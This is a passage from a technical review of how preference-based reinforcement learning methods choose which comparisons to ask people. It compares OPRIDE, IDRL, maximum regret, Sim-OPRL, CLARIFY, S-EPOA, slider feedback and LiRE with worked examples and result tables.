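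OPRIDE starts with no answers, so its early questions have the same problem, but it still chooses all ten. If the baseline used votes to choose only three of its questions and picked the other seven at random, the main comparison is mostly between chosen questions and random ones.

### More answers, and answers from people

Yang and colleagues also gave OPRIDE larger budgets on four of the harder tasks.

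| Answers | Hammer | Coffee-push | Disassemble | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50.3 | 56.7 | 26.6 | 50.9 |
| 20 | 75.9 | 55.3 | 30.6 | 76.8 |
| 30 | 79.1 | 58.9 | 35.7 | 82.7 |
| 100 | 79.9 | 59.5 | 38.3 | 84.0 |

Ten answers are enough for coffee-push, but on hammer and push, going from 10 to 20 answers adds about 26 points. Going from 30 to 100 adds little more than a point on average. By then, the recordings or the policy learner probably limit performance, and more answers can't improve either. These figures cover only OPRIDE, so they can't show whether other criteria would catch up with it by 100 answers.

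Some of the numbers are hard to reconcile with others in the paper. Push scores 50.9 with ten answers here but 59.1 in the main results. In the first column of the same series, headed "1 (BC)", push scores 1.2. BC normally stands for behavioural cloning, or plain imitation of the recordings, but IQL with zero rewards should also amount to imitation, and it scored 57.5 on push.

The only test with real people used five Atari games, which the program saw as images. Fifteen people with gaming experience each made 50 comparisons per game. OPRIDE got the highest score in every game, as shown here in game points:

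| Game | Vote counting | IDRL | OPRIDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 9.6 | 15.3 | 17.8 |
| Breakout | 125.9 | 153.7 | 256.7 |
| Q*bert | 7,925 | 8,294 | 13,535 |
| Seaquest | 2,784 | 2,941 | 3,478 |
| Asterix | 165 | 357 | 427 |

These results suggest that the whole method can handle images and human error, which is more than most work on offline queries has shown. But they are hard to interpret as a comparison of questions. For each game, fifteen people made 50 comparisons each, or 750 in total. Yang and colleagues don't say whether a training run used all 750 or one person's 50, but both are far more than ten.

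They also write that OPRIDE selected the questions for these people, but they don't say whether the other methods chose their own. If every method learned from answers to OPRIDE's questions, the test compares only how the methods use answers. There is no version with random questions and the same scheduling, and no control with zero rewards.

### Votes or sizes, rewards or values

Four criteria would separate the two changes that OPRIDE makes to vote counting.

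| | Count the votes | Measure the size |
|---|---|---|
| **Use the return along the segment** | Vote counting as Shin and colleagues define it | Distance between the models' return gaps |
| **Use the value** | Votes on which segment has the higher value | OPRIDE |

Comparing the columns would show the effect of size, and comparing the rows the effect of value. All four criteria would need the same starting answers, reward network, scheduling and number of models, with the discount factor tuned separately for each. Using only two models would put the criteria in the left-hand column at a disadvantage, so the experiment should use at least seven. Yang and colleagues timed runs with five and ten models but report no scores for them, so it isn't known whether a larger ensemble would help OPRIDE too.

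The script should be run both with answers that are always correct and with answers that include Bradley-Terry errors. People make mistakes when two options are nearly tied, so using only error-free answers could underestimate how useful the size of the value difference is when people answer.

The experiment also needs to control for the quality of the recordings. In the Meta-World data, only one recording in twenty comes from the controller at its best, so ten pairs picked at random have a 36% chance of containing none of these. A criterion that favours large gaps in value may do well because it puts a good attempt next to a bad one early on, whether or not the models disagree about which is better. One way to test this would be to ignore disagreement and ask about the pair with the largest *average* gap in value. If that did as well as OPRIDE, the benefit would come from showing people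 good behaviour rather than from measuring the models' uncertainty.

This would take little computing. Testing five criteria on seven tasks, with five seeds and both kinds of script, would require 350 runs. At a little over an hour each, they would take about two and a half weeks on one graphics card, not counting tuning.

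## Regret and expected utility: what the answer is worth to the policy

A person's answer can make the reward model more accurate without changing what the robot does. Such an answer is worth nothing to an owner who only wants the robot to behave well. The value of an answer is how much it improves the final policy's expected return, and a program can rank questions by this value instead of by how much they reveal about the reward.

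### A question that teaches a lot and changes nothing

*Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner et al., 2021) describes a robot that collects food for a person whose tastes it doesn't know. The robot can take only four steps, and two routes could be the best. Both collect the cherry and neither collects the pear, but one collects the apple and the other the corn. A program that tries to learn the whole reward asks the person to rate all four items, although ratings of the apple and the corn would be enough to choose between the routes.

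The paper gives no values for the items, so suppose the cherry is worth 5 and the pear, which is out of reach, is worth either 10 or 0. Either the apple is worth 3 and the corn 1, or the reverse. All four combinations are equally likely, and the person's errors in comparing items follow the Bradley-Terry model.

| Question | Predicted gaps | Information gain (nats) | Expected return before the answer | Expected return after it |
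|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pear or cherry? | +5, −5 | 0.65 | 7 | 7 |
| Apple or corn? | +2, −2 | 0.33 | 7 | 7.76 |

The first answer almost settles what the pear is worth, but the robot can't reach the pear, so both routes still return 7 on average. The second answer carries half as much information, but the robot gets the better item 88% of the time by following it, which raises its expected return to 5 + 0.88 × 3 + 0.12 × 1 = 7.76.

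Write EU* for the expected return of the best policy given what the program believes now, and EU*(x) for the same quantity after the person picks option x. The expected value of information is then

EVOI = Σ_x P(x) · EU*(x) − EU*.

It is zero whenever the same policy stays best after every possible answer.

The value of an answer depends directly on the size of the gaps. Suppose the robot has only two policies, and two equally likely models predict gaps of +g and −g between them. Without an answer, the program has to guess, and half the time it loses g. An error-free answer therefore reduces the expected loss by g/2. A person who makes Bradley-Terry errors picks the worse policy with probability 1/(1 + e^g), and each such mistake loses g, so their answer is worth g/2 − g/(1 + e^g).

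| Gaps | Value if the person never errs | Lost to errors | Value of the answer | Information gain (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±0.1 | 0.05 | 0.0475 | 0.0025 | 0.001 |
| ±1 | 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| ±2 | 1 | 0.24 | 0.76 | 0.33 |
| ±5 | 2.5 | 0.03 | 2.47 | 0.65 |
| ±10 | 5 | 0.0005 | 5.00 | 0.69 |

Going from ±5 to ±10 adds very little information but doubles the value of the answer, because the wrong policy would now have twice the regret. The answer to the near-tie has little value to begin with, and the person's errors remove almost all of it.

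### The best shortlist is also the best question

Computing this value exactly takes a lot of work. For every pair that the program might show, and for each possible answer, it has to find the policy that would then be best. Viappiani and Boutilier (2010), in *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets*, found a shortcut for systems that recommend products. Instead of working out how much a customer's choice would improve the next recommendation, the program works out how much the customer would gain by simply keeping the chosen product. For a set of products S, this expected utility of selection is

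EUS(S) = Σ_x P(x) · EU(x | the person picked x).

A set of products is worth at least as much when used as a question as when used as a shortlist, because once the customer has chosen, the program can always recommend the chosen product and might find a better one. If customers never err, the best shortlist of two products is also the best pair to ask about.

Viappiani and Boutilier (2020), in *On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets*, prove this by replacing each option in a question with whatever would be best if the person picked that option. Pair C, with gaps of +10 and +1, can show how the replacement works. Suppose its second option is worth 0, so that the first is worth 10 or 1, and add a third option that is worth 5 under both models. Without an answer, the program would choose the first option, with an expected return of 5.5. If the program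 asks about C and the person picks the second option, model 2 is almost certainly right, and the program switches to the third option. That happens about 13% of the time and makes the question worth 0.54. (If the third option didn't exist, the first would stay best after either answer, and C would be worth nothing.)

The replacement keeps the first option and swaps the second for the third. The new pair has gaps of +5 and −4, and asking about it is worth 1.95. With error-free answers, replacing a question's options in this way always gives a shortlist worth at least as much as the question. No question can therefore be worth more than the best shortlist.

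The result also holds if people err at a constant rate. Under Bradley-Terry errors it holds approximately, because errors on a two-way choice lose at most about 0.28 utility on average when β is 1. This average loss is largest when the two options differ in utility by about 1.28, since mistakes lose little utility when the gap is smaller and quickly become rare as it grows.

The theorem covers options that a person could end up with, such as products or whole policies. It doesn't apply directly to comparisons of short recorded segments, such as two-second clips, because those aren't options a person could end up with.

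Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), in *APRIL*, applied the idea to whole runs of a robot. The robot performs one new run at a time, and an expert judges whether it beats the best run so far. The score of a new run u against the best run u* is

EUS(u) = E_w[max(⟨w, u⟩, ⟨w, u*⟩)],

where w ranges over all reward weights that fit the earlier answers, and ⟨w, u⟩ is the return of the run under those weights. Suppose one candidate would beat u* by 10 under a fifth of these weights and lose under the rest. It raises the score by 2. A candidate that would win by 1 under half of the weights raises it by only 0.5. Vote counting would rank them the other way round, at 0.16 and 0.25.

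Averaging over all the weights is intractable, so Akrour and colleagues fit one set of weights on the assumption that the new run wins and another on the assumption that it loses. They weight each set by how easily it fits the earlier answers. On two simulated tasks with scripted preferences, driving a car up a hill and choosing drug doses for cancer patients, APRIL needed about 15 comparisons to match a method that starts from an expert's demonstration. Akrour and colleagues acknowledge that the approximation gives up the guarantees of the exact criterion. APRIL also needs a robot that can perform new runs, and an offline program doesn't have one.

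### Policies that are costly if the other reward is right

A program can also start from the worst mistake it might make. Regret is the return lost, or the extra cost incurred, by following a policy that is best under the wrong reward. Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020), in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, measure it as a ratio. If P is the best path under weights w_P, its regret under other weights w_Q is

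r(w_P, w_Q) = cost of P under w_Q / lowest possible cost under w_Q.

The program samples many sets of weights and finds the best path for each. It then asks the person to compare the two paths, P and Q, that maximize the sum r(w_P, w_Q) + r(w_Q, w_P) multiplied by the probabilities of w_P and w_Q, the weights that produced them.

If each step in the maze costs 1, the southern route from J costs 3 and the northern route costs 2 plus the penalty for the puddle. Suppose the penalty is 4 under one set of weights and 0 under another. The northern route then costs twice the minimum under the first set, and the southern route costs 1.5 times the minimum under the second, so the two ratios sum to 3.5. With penalties of 1.1 and 0.9, the best route still differs between the two sets of weights, but the sum is 2.07, barely above its minimum of 2.

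Multiplying all the costs under one set of weights by ten leaves the ratio unchanged, so a model with inflated rewards can't dominate the ranking. But costs that the routes share lower the ratio. If the robot had to walk ten steps to reach J, the sum would drop from 3.5 to 2.31, even though the choice of route would matter just as much.

Adding the two regrets can also favour a pointless question. Suppose that path P costs ten times the minimum under w_Q, while path Q is as good as P under w_P. The sum is 11, but the robot can safely take Q whichever weights are right. If two paths each cost three times the minimum under the other's weights, the sum is only 6, but the answer determines which path the robot should take. If regret is a difference in return and both models are equally likely, an error-free answer is worth half the *smaller* regret. The sum of the two differences is the distance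 between the models' gaps, which is OPRIDE's score.

Wilde and colleagues compared maximum regret with the information-gain method from *Asking Easy Questions*. Simulated users with Bradley-Terry errors answered ten questions in each of 200 trials per experiment. In a driving task with four features, the two methods performed about equally well. With more features, maximum regret brought the average extra cost close to zero by the eighth question, while information gain improved little after the sixth. In a navigation task with 19 weights, nearly all the maximum-regret trials converged after five questions, while information gain still had an average extra cost of about 15% after eight.

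The regret questions were also easier to answer, even though the criterion has no term for ease. On the simple driving task, simulated users chose the truly better path 94% of the time with maximum regret and 84% with information gain. Paths that differ greatly in cost are easy to tell apart, so maximizing regret tends to avoid near-ties. Wilde and colleagues did not run a study with real users.

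### Learning only about differences in return

Maximum regret and expected utility of selection compare complete behaviours. IDRL, the method of Lindner and colleagues, can use any question relevant to the choice between policies, including a comparison of short clips, so it is easier to apply to recorded segments.

The program draws a reward function from its current beliefs, trains a policy for it, and repeats this to get a set of plausibly optimal policies. Write Ĝ(π) for its uncertain estimate of the return of policy π. It then takes two steps:

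1. It picks the policies π₁ and π₂ for which the difference Ĝ(π₁) − Ĝ(π₂) is most uncertain, as measured by entropy.
2. It asks the question whose answer has the highest information gain about that difference.

In the food example, the difference between the two routes is the value of the apple minus the value of the corn. The cherry cancels out and the pear never appears, so the pear question scores zero.

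With Gaussian beliefs, maximising the entropy in the first step means picking the pair of policies whose difference in return has the largest variance, so two policies that might differ by 10 come before two that might differ by 0.1. Lindner and colleagues considered asking the question that would be most informative about *which* policy is best, but rejected this partly because the program would then use up questions on policies with nearly the same return.

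The IDRL experiments used two simulated robots that had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal. A script rated clips instead of comparing them. The table shows the regret after 20 answers, averaged over 30 runs.

| How the program chose questions | Swimming robot | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 11.8 | 15 |
| Information gain about the reward | 13.3 | 17.2 |
| IDRL, candidate policies computed once | 7.6 | 12 |
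| IDRL, candidate policies updated 20 times | 2.4 | 2.2 |

IDRL first asked about clips near the robot's starting position, then about clips farther along as the learned policy began to travel, while the other methods spread their questions along the whole corridor. The results with comparisons were less striking. On the simple driving task, IDRL was only slightly better than information gain. On eight standard tasks with neural networks and 1,400 comparisons each, it learned faster on average, but on a few, including HalfCheetah, it did worse than asking random questions.

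### Comparing simulated runs

IDRL assumes that the robot can practise cheaply in the real environment. Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, remove that assumption with Sim-OPRL, which replaces the environment with a model learned from the recordings. It works as follows:

1. The program trains several models of how the environment responds to actions. Where they disagree, the recordings probably contain too little data.
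2. It trains several reward models on the answers so far and, for each one, a policy that does well in the learned environment. The policy's reward is R_i − λu, where R_i is the prediction of reward model i, u is the disagreement about the environment, and λ sets the size of the penalty.
3. It simulates runs of these policies and shows the person the two runs for which two reward models' predicted probabilities differ most.
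4. After the last answer, it trains a final policy with penalties for uncertainty about both the environment and the reward.

The search for questions keeps a policy as a candidate if even one reward model ranks it first, which makes the search optimistic about the reward. The search is pessimistic about the environment because a simulated run through situations the data covers poorly may show something that could never happen.

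Pace and colleagues prove error bounds for questions about recordings and about simulated runs. The bound for recordings includes a factor that grows when the recorded pairs provide little information about the rewards the best policy would collect. Simulation removes this factor because the program can produce the missing comparisons. The number of answers needed then grows as 1/(ε − ε_T)², where ε is the acceptable shortfall in return and ε_T is the part of it caused by errors in the learned environment. If the acceptable shortfall is 20 and those errors account for 10 of it, a perfect model of the environment would cut the number of answers to a quarter.

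The team counted how many answers each method needed to get within 20 points of the best policy on a 0-to-100 scale, averaging over six runs.

| Task | Most uncertain recorded pairs | Simulated runs (Sim-OPRL) | Runs in the real environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small constructed example | 30 | 4 | 4 |
| Grid world | 66 | 49 | 32 |
| Four rooms | 53 | 41 | 25 |
| HalfCheetah, random data | 71 | 50 | 36 |
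| Sepsis treatment | 642 | 225 | 75 |

Apart from the constructed example, Sim-OPRL needed between about a quarter and two thirds fewer answers. Pace and colleagues conclude that choosing questions by their bearing on the policy is more efficient than maximising information about the reward. But their experiment doesn't isolate the effect of choosing questions this way, because the simulated runs also came from newly trained policies. As with OPRIDE, part of the saving may come from showing people better behaviour. Simulating runs of plausible policies and then pairing them at random would separate the two effects.

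Step 2 subtracts uncertainty about the environment from a plan's score because the program learns offline. *UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) also plans inside a learned model, but it *adds* this uncertainty. Its robot learns online, so when a plan looks good only because the model is wrong, the robot tries it and corrects the model. An offline program that added uncertainty would fill its questions with behaviour that may be impossible, and it couldn't try that behaviour to correct its model.

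Caution about the limits of the data also matters when people compare single actions. Zhou, Luo and Huang (2026), in *Conservative Query and Adaptive Regularization for Offline RL under Uncertainty Estimation*, study a setting where the recordings already include rewards and an expert compares the policy's action with the recorded one. Like an earlier method, theirs prioritizes pairs whose actions are furthest apart, but it discards any action that looks too unlike the recordings. The expert may rightly prefer an unfamiliar action, but training on that correct answer can still make the policy worse by inflating the action's estimated value and pulling the policy into situations that the data can't support.

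Distance between actions is a poor measure of how much the choice between them matters. Swerving left and swerving right around an obstacle are far apart as actions but may be equally good. Zhou and colleagues' method filters out risky questions but doesn't estimate what an answer is worth to the policy.

### How size enters each criterion

The four test pairs can be scored again by treating the two options in each pair as the only available policies. The table calculates regret from differences in return because the pairs specify only those differences.

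| Pair | Predicted gaps | Value of the answer | Sum of the two regrets | IDRL: standard deviation of the difference in return | Sim-OPRL: difference in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.1, −0.1 | 0.0025 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| B | +5, −5 | 2.47 | 10 | 5 | 0.99 |
| C | +10, +1 | 0 | excluded | excluded | excluded |
| D | +20, +10 | 0 | excluded | excluded | excluded |

All four criteria put B far ahead of A, which vote counting can't do. They also reject C and D, because the second option isn't best under either model, so no decision depends on the answer. That can change when the robot has other options, as the third option in C showed. Vote counting rejects these pairs too, but based only on the pair itself.

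The criteria treat very large gaps differently. Replacing B's gaps with +50 and −50 would multiply its score by about ten in the first three columns of scores and leave it almost unchanged under Sim-OPRL. That makes Sim-OPRL less sensitive to inflated rewards but also less able to prioritize the mistakes that lose the most reward.

### Does a better reward model give a better policy?

Hu and colleagues introduced the term query-policy misalignment for questions that improve the reward model in places that don't matter for the policy. For online learning, they proposed taking questions from the current policy's recent behaviour, which improved results for the same amount of feedback.

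Other experiments show why learning an accurate reward and learning a good policy are different goals. Wilde and colleagues drew 3,000 random sets of weights for the simple driving task. The errors in the weights were spread evenly, but the errors in the resulting paths clustered around a few values, because many different rewards lead to the same driving. In the same task, choosing comparisons by information gain produced more accurate weights than choosing them by maximum regret, but the car drove no better. Lindner and colleagues likewise found that IDRL produced better policies without necessarily learning a more accurate reward overall.

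There is less evidence from fixed datasets, but it supports the same conclusion. Zhou and Biyik's more accurate rewards did not produce better policies, and in the main comparison on Shin and colleagues' larger maze, the more accurate reward produced the worse policy. Sim-OPRL's savings are the most direct offline evidence, though the method also changed what people saw.

Hu and colleagues' remedy is harder to apply offline than their diagnosis, because an offline policy produces no recent behaviour. If the recordings are random, none of them may resemble what a good policy would do. A program could favour the recordings closest to its current policy, or simulate new ones as Sim-OPRL does.

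Offline learning also gives the program more reason to ask a few questions about behaviour that no good policy would choose, because nobody sees the new policy in time to correct a reward model that overrates such behaviour. A criterion that considers only plausibly optimal policies will select these questions only if at least one of its reward models already overrates the bad behaviour. If all the models underrate the same good behaviour, the criterion will never select a question about it.

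### Costs and blind spots

Finding the best policy for every plausible reward is slow. On the corridor tasks, IDRL took about 40 hours per run, compared with two or three for the simpler methods. Computing the candidate policies only once cut this to about 20 hours for the swimming robot and 10 for the four-legged one, but it also led to the higher regret shown in the table above.

Whether that is too much depends on whose time the program saves. On the sepsis task, Sim-OPRL needed 417 fewer answers than the recorded pairs did. At four seconds per answer, that saves less than half an hour. If a doctor needed five minutes to compare two courses of treatment, it would save about 35 hours.

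A more serious worry is that the candidate policies come from reward models that may be badly wrong after only a few answers. If the best policy isn't among the candidates, the program may never ask the question that would reveal it. The corridor results are mildly reassuring, since even candidates computed once, at the start of training, produced better questions than random choice did. But the reward model in those experiments used suitable features of the state. Neural networks trained on two or three comparisons may be less reliable, so it seems sensible to start with some random questions and keep asking a few later.

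Looking only one question ahead can also make a program stop learning too early. Suppose it gives model 1 a weight of 0.9 and model 2 a weight of 0.1, and they predict gaps of +2 and −2. An answer that favours model 2 multiplies its odds by 7.4, which isn't enough to overcome odds of 9 to 1. The decision stays the same after either answer, so the question has a value of zero. Two such answers in a row would reverse the decision, and the chance of this makes asking twice worth about 0.13. Information gain and IDRL both give the first question a positive score, because even an answer that can't change the decision alone reduces the uncertainty about the difference in return. A program that ranks questions by their immediate value could use either score to break ties at zero.

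The last difficulty is that a reward may have to serve several tasks. Lindner and colleagues concede that IDRL may not be the best way to learn a reward that generalises, because they designed it to find a good policy in a single environment. In the food example, the robot never learns what the pear is worth. If it later moves to a place where it must choose between the pear and the cherry, the answer to the pear question would have been worth 2.47. If the apple and the corn play no part in that second task, the pear question is the better one to ask when the chance of the move exceeds about 31%.

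How much a reward learned for one task helps with another seems to depend on its features. Wilde and colleagues tested learned weights in new traffic situations, where features such as speed and distance to other cars still applied. Regret in the original situation had a correlation of 0.92 with regret in the new ones, compared with 0.28 for the error in the weights. In the navigation task, where each weight described one area of the map, neither measure predicted regret on new routes.

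If the owner knows the later tasks in advance, the program can add the plausible policies for those tasks to its candidates and average the value of each answer over all of them. If nobody knows what the reward will be used for, the program has no known decisions to improve, so seeking information about the reward itself makes more sense.

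## Near-ties, noisy answers and the strength people feel

The criteria so far score a pair by what reward models predict about it, but the person who answers sees only two short clips and sometimes can't tell which is better. A guess may make the reward model less accurate, and a skipped question wastes part of the budget.

### Disagreement leads to near-ties

Mu, Luan and colleagues (2024), in *S-EPOA*, tested how often people misjudge near-ties. They watched pairs of 1.5-second clips of simulated robots themselves and picked the better one, judging 60 pairs for each size of gap in true return. The smaller the gap, the less often their choices matched the true reward. Mu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *CLARIFY*, ran a similar test in which people could skip unclear pairs. As the gap shrank, people skipped more pairs and also made more mistakes on the ones they answered. (The two papers have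 the same lead author, Ni Mu.)

Ranking pairs by disagreement can make this problem worse. In *S-EPOA*, Mu and colleagues consider a pair with a true gap of Δ and models whose estimates of each return have independent errors with standard deviation c. The variance of the predicted probabilities is then approximately

m(1 − m)(1 − 1/t), with m = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/t)) and t = √(1 + πc²/4).

For c = 2, this is 0.127 when the two clips are equal and 0.037 when the true gap is 5. If the uncertainty is the same for every clip, the models' predictions differ most on the pairs that people find hardest to judge.

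This is a problem for pair B, where two models predict gaps of +5 and −5. Its information gain is high on the assumption that one of the models is right. If both are wrong, in opposite directions, the true gap may be near zero, and the person's choice is then close to random. An answer of "equal" would be useful because it contradicts both models.

The proof assumes that a model's errors on the two clips are independent, which is unlikely if the clips look alike. A network gives similar inputs similar scores, so most of the error cancels when the program subtracts one score from the other. The argument is stronger for clips that look different but are about equally good.

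The experiments in *CLARIFY* support this. A script answered the questions and skipped any pair whose true returns differed by less than half the average return of a clip. The table gives the percentage of questions the script could answer. The baseline is a plain reward model whose questions were apparently chosen at random.

| Task | Baseline | Disagreement | CLARIFY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dial-turn | 47 | 32 | 76 |
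| Hammer | 50 | 13 | 63 |
| Sweep-into | 37 | 26 | 69 |
| Walker-walk | 36 | 16 | 47 |

Choosing questions by disagreement roughly halved the share that were answerable but still produced better policies than the baseline, with an average success rate of 46% against 25% on seven Meta-World tasks. A method can evidently do well with fewer usable answers, although the disagreement method also trains an ensemble, which may explain part of the improvement.

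The easiest questions get reliable answers but add little information. On pair D, where the predicted gaps are +20 and +10, hardly anyone would choose wrongly, but both models already predict the answer. Information gain uses the models' own predictions to balance how reliable an answer would be against how much it would add. *S-EPOA* and *CLARIFY* instead add a separate estimate of how easy the clips are to tell apart.

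### S-EPOA: comparing different skills

S-EPOA is an online method. Before it asks anything, the robot practises for 500,000 to a million steps without a reward and learns a range of distinct behaviours, called skills. A network then learns to predict R(z), the total learned reward that the robot collects when it uses skill z. For two clips that come from skills z₀ and z₁, the score is

(1 + |R(z₀) − R(z₁)|) · (1 + Var(P)),

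where Var(P) is the variance of the predicted probabilities. The program rescales both the difference and the variance to lie between 0 and 1.

For the four test pairs, assume that the difference between the skills equals the models' average predicted gap. Pair B scores 2 because the disagreement is at its maximum and the difference is zero. Pair D also scores 2, because the difference is large and the models agree. C scores 1.47 and A scores 1.00. The formula therefore ranks the near-tie last, but it scores a pair the models agree on as highly as one that splits them. A pair with both a large difference and strong disagreement would score highest, but none of the four has both.

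Mu and colleagues tested S-EPOA with a script that answered at random whenever the total returns of the two full runs differed by less than a set share of the recent average return (10%, 20% or 30%). S-EPOA beat methods that choose by disagreement in most environments. At the 30% setting, the share of pairs that the script could distinguish rose with S-EPOA from 24% to 46% for a walking robot trained to run, but only from 25% to 29% for a running four-legged robot.

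The script suits S-EPOA unusually well because the script's errors depend on the returns of full runs, which S-EPOA's skill term estimates, whereas a person judges 1.5 seconds of video. A small test with human labels is more convincing. Those labels matched the true reward more often on S-EPOA's questions than on those of three other methods, although each method got only 60 labels per task and the labellers were again members of the team.

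S-EPOA also learned faster when the script made no errors. Easier questions had no mistakes to prevent there, so something else must have contributed. In an ablation, practising skills beforehand improved results even when the program chose its questions by disagreement. As with OPRIDE, some of the benefit may come from showing more varied behaviour.

An offline program can't practise skills, but it could replace R(z) with the predicted return of the whole recording each clip comes from. S-EPOA's results don't show whether that would work.

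### CLARIFY: learning which pairs are clear

CLARIFY works offline and learns from the questions people skip. An encoder network turns each clip into an embedding, a list of numbers that places the clip at a point in space. Training adjusts the encoder with two main losses.

The ambiguity loss pushes two clips apart if the person could choose between them and pulls them together if the person skipped the pair. By itself, it ignores which clip won and tends to overfit when there are few answers. The quadrilateral loss therefore takes two answered questions at a time. It pulls the two winners together and the two losers together, and pushes each winner away from the other question's loser. This assumes that winners resemble each other, which can fail for a particular pair of questions because the winner of one may be worse than the loser of the other. Over many questions, though, good clips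 win more often. When Mu and colleagues applied this loss to 1,000 points with values from 0 to 1, the points ended up in a smooth progression from low to high.

The program chooses new questions using how often people could answer at each distance. If c is the share of clear pairs at a given distance, the program computes two weights for that distance, one proportional to max(0, 2c − 1) and one proportional to c/(1 − c). It scales each set of weights to sum to 1 over all distances, averages the two, and samples pairs according to this average.

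Suppose people could answer 20% of pairs at short distances, 60% at medium distances and 90% at long ones. The averaged weights are 0.01, 0.17 and 0.82. If half the candidate pairs are short, 40% are medium and 10% are long, people could answer 43% of randomly chosen pairs. After reweighting, they could answer 74%. The program then ranks the remaining pairs by disagreement, so it filters for clarity first instead of combining clarity and uncertainty in a single score.

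On the seven Meta-World tasks, CLARIFY's average success rate was 58%, compared with 46% for disagreement alone and 87% for the true reward. When the script skipped more pairs, CLARIFY's average fell to 55% and the average for disagreement alone fell to 40%.

Selecting only the clearest pairs did worse:

| Task | CLARIFY | Clearest pairs only | Disagreement only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dial-turn | 77.5 | 61.3 | 57.3 |
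| Sweep-into | 68.0 | 48.6 | 61.0 |

Mu and colleagues suspect that the clearest pairs were too similar to each other. Pair D suggests a second reason: the reward model could already predict many of the answers.

In a test with people, each method got 100 questions about a walking robot in each of three runs. With CLARIFY, people answered 63% of the questions and were right on 87% of those. With disagreement, they answered 53% and were right on 67%. So for every 100 questions, people gave about 55 right answers and 8 wrong ones with CLARIFY, compared with 36 right and 18 wrong with disagreement. The final policy's return was 421 with CLARIFY and 266 with disagreement. The difference is large, but it comes from only one task and three runs.

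CLARIFY needs answers before it can learn which comparisons people find clear. On dial-turn, it led the comparison method by 10 points with 100 answers and by 27 with 500. (The paper calls the comparison method the plain baseline, but that method's scores at 1,000 answers match those of the disagreement method in the main results.) With only ten answers, CLARIFY's encoder would have almost nothing to learn from.

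### Asking for the strength on a slider

S-EPOA and CLARIFY still only let the person choose an option or skip. Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, asked people to place a slider between two options. Each end means a strong preference for the option on that side, and the middle means no preference.

In their model, the slider position is the reward gap divided by a constant β, capped at 1 in either direction, plus Gaussian noise. β is the smallest gap for which the person moves the slider all the way. β is unknown, so the program estimates it together with the reward.

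The slider makes different questions worth asking. These are the positions that the two models would predict for the four test pairs:

| Pair | Predicted gaps | Positions if β = 20 | Positions if β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.1, −0.1 | +0.005, −0.005 | +0.01, −0.01 |
| B | +5, −5 | +0.25, −0.25 | +0.5, −0.5 |
| C | +10, +1 | +0.5, +0.05 | +1, +0.1 |
| D | +20, +10 | +1, +0.5 | +1, +1 |

If β is 20, the predicted positions for D are as far apart as those for B, so D's OPRIDE score is no longer too high. If β is 10, the person would move the slider all the way for either of D's gaps, so the question is useless again. Pair A is a poor question in both cases, especially since the sliders in the user studies moved in steps of 0.1.

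Wilde and colleagues tried both information gain and maximum regret with the slider. Information gain sums over every slider position the person might choose, so the slider changes how it ranks questions. Maximum regret doesn't depend on the possible answers, so the slider affects the next question only through what the program has learned so far.

An experiment in a driving simulation with ten features compared using the slider with picking one of the two options or "about equal". It measured how closely the learned weights aligned with the true ones after 20 questions, where 1 is a perfect match.

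| How the program chose questions | Choice | Slider |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| Maximum regret | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| Information gain | 0.77 | 0.86 |

Random questions with a slider did nearly as well as the best-chosen questions without one, but the simulated users followed the slider model with noise of only 0.1. In pilot trials with people, the noise was closer to 0.35, which is large on a scale from −1 to 1.

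In two user studies, with 18 and 14 people, a robot arm served a drink. After ten questions, the rewards learned from a person's slider answers predicted their other slider answers better than the rewards learned from choices did. But people didn't rate the resulting behaviour significantly higher, and they found the slider slightly harder to use and no more expressive. Asking how strongly people felt improved the reward model but didn't detectably improve the robot's behaviour, much as in the experiments on query-policy misalignment.

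### Ranked lists: strength from ordinary choices

Choi, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, infer the relative strength of preferences without asking for it. Their method, LiRE, sorts clips into a ranked list. A person compares each new clip with the one in the middle of the list, then with the one in the middle of the half where the new clip belongs, and so on until it has a place. If the person calls two clips equal, the clips share a place.

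Placing a new clip among 15 ranked clips takes at most four answers, and the program can then derive how that clip compares with all 15. With LiRE's default of 100 answers per list, each answer produced about 11 training pairs on average. The clips are less varied, however, because 500 answers covered only about 240 of them, while 500 separate pairs would cover 1,000.

If clip c beats b and b beats a, the gap between c and a under the Bradley-Terry model is the sum of the other two gaps, so a model trained on all three pairs learns to score c further above a than above b. But a ranking doesn't determine the sizes of the gaps. Four clips with returns of 0, 1, 2 and 100 have the same ranking as four with returns of 0, 1, 2 and 3.

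LiRE changes which comparisons people are asked to make, without using a reward model. Its sorting procedure selects the clip to compare with each new one, and each answer roughly halves the new clip's possible places in the list. The last comparisons in a search are often near-ties, but a mistake there moves the clip only a place or two. A mistake on a clear pair early in the search does more damage, because it can put the clip in the wrong half of the list and reverse many of the derived pairs. The procedure also assumes that preferences are transitive, meaning that someone who prefers c to b and b to a also prefers c to a.

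On eight Meta-World tasks with 500 scripted answers, LiRE's average success rate was 75%, compared with 43% for disagreement and 40% for the plain baseline. The lists account for only part of this lead. LiRE also replaces the Bradley-Terry formula with R₁/(R₁ + R₂), where R₁ and R₂ are the predicted returns, which must be positive. The chance of preferring an option then depends on the ratio of the returns instead of the difference. An ablation tested the two changes separately:

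| Task | Neither | Lists only | Ratio only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box-close | 10.3 | 22.7 | 11.3 | 51.5 |
| Dial-turn | 50.2 | 65.9 | 77.3 | 79.1 |
| Lever-pull | 50.5 | 57.9 | 70.2 | 95.7 |

When a script reversed up to 30% of the answers at random, LiRE's performance fell less than that of the ratio formula without lists. LiRE depended more on how finely the answerer could distinguish clips, and it lost much of its advantage when the script called more pairs equal. In *CLARIFY*'s experiments, where the script skipped close pairs, LiRE averaged 37% on the seven Meta-World tasks, compared with 46% for disagreement.

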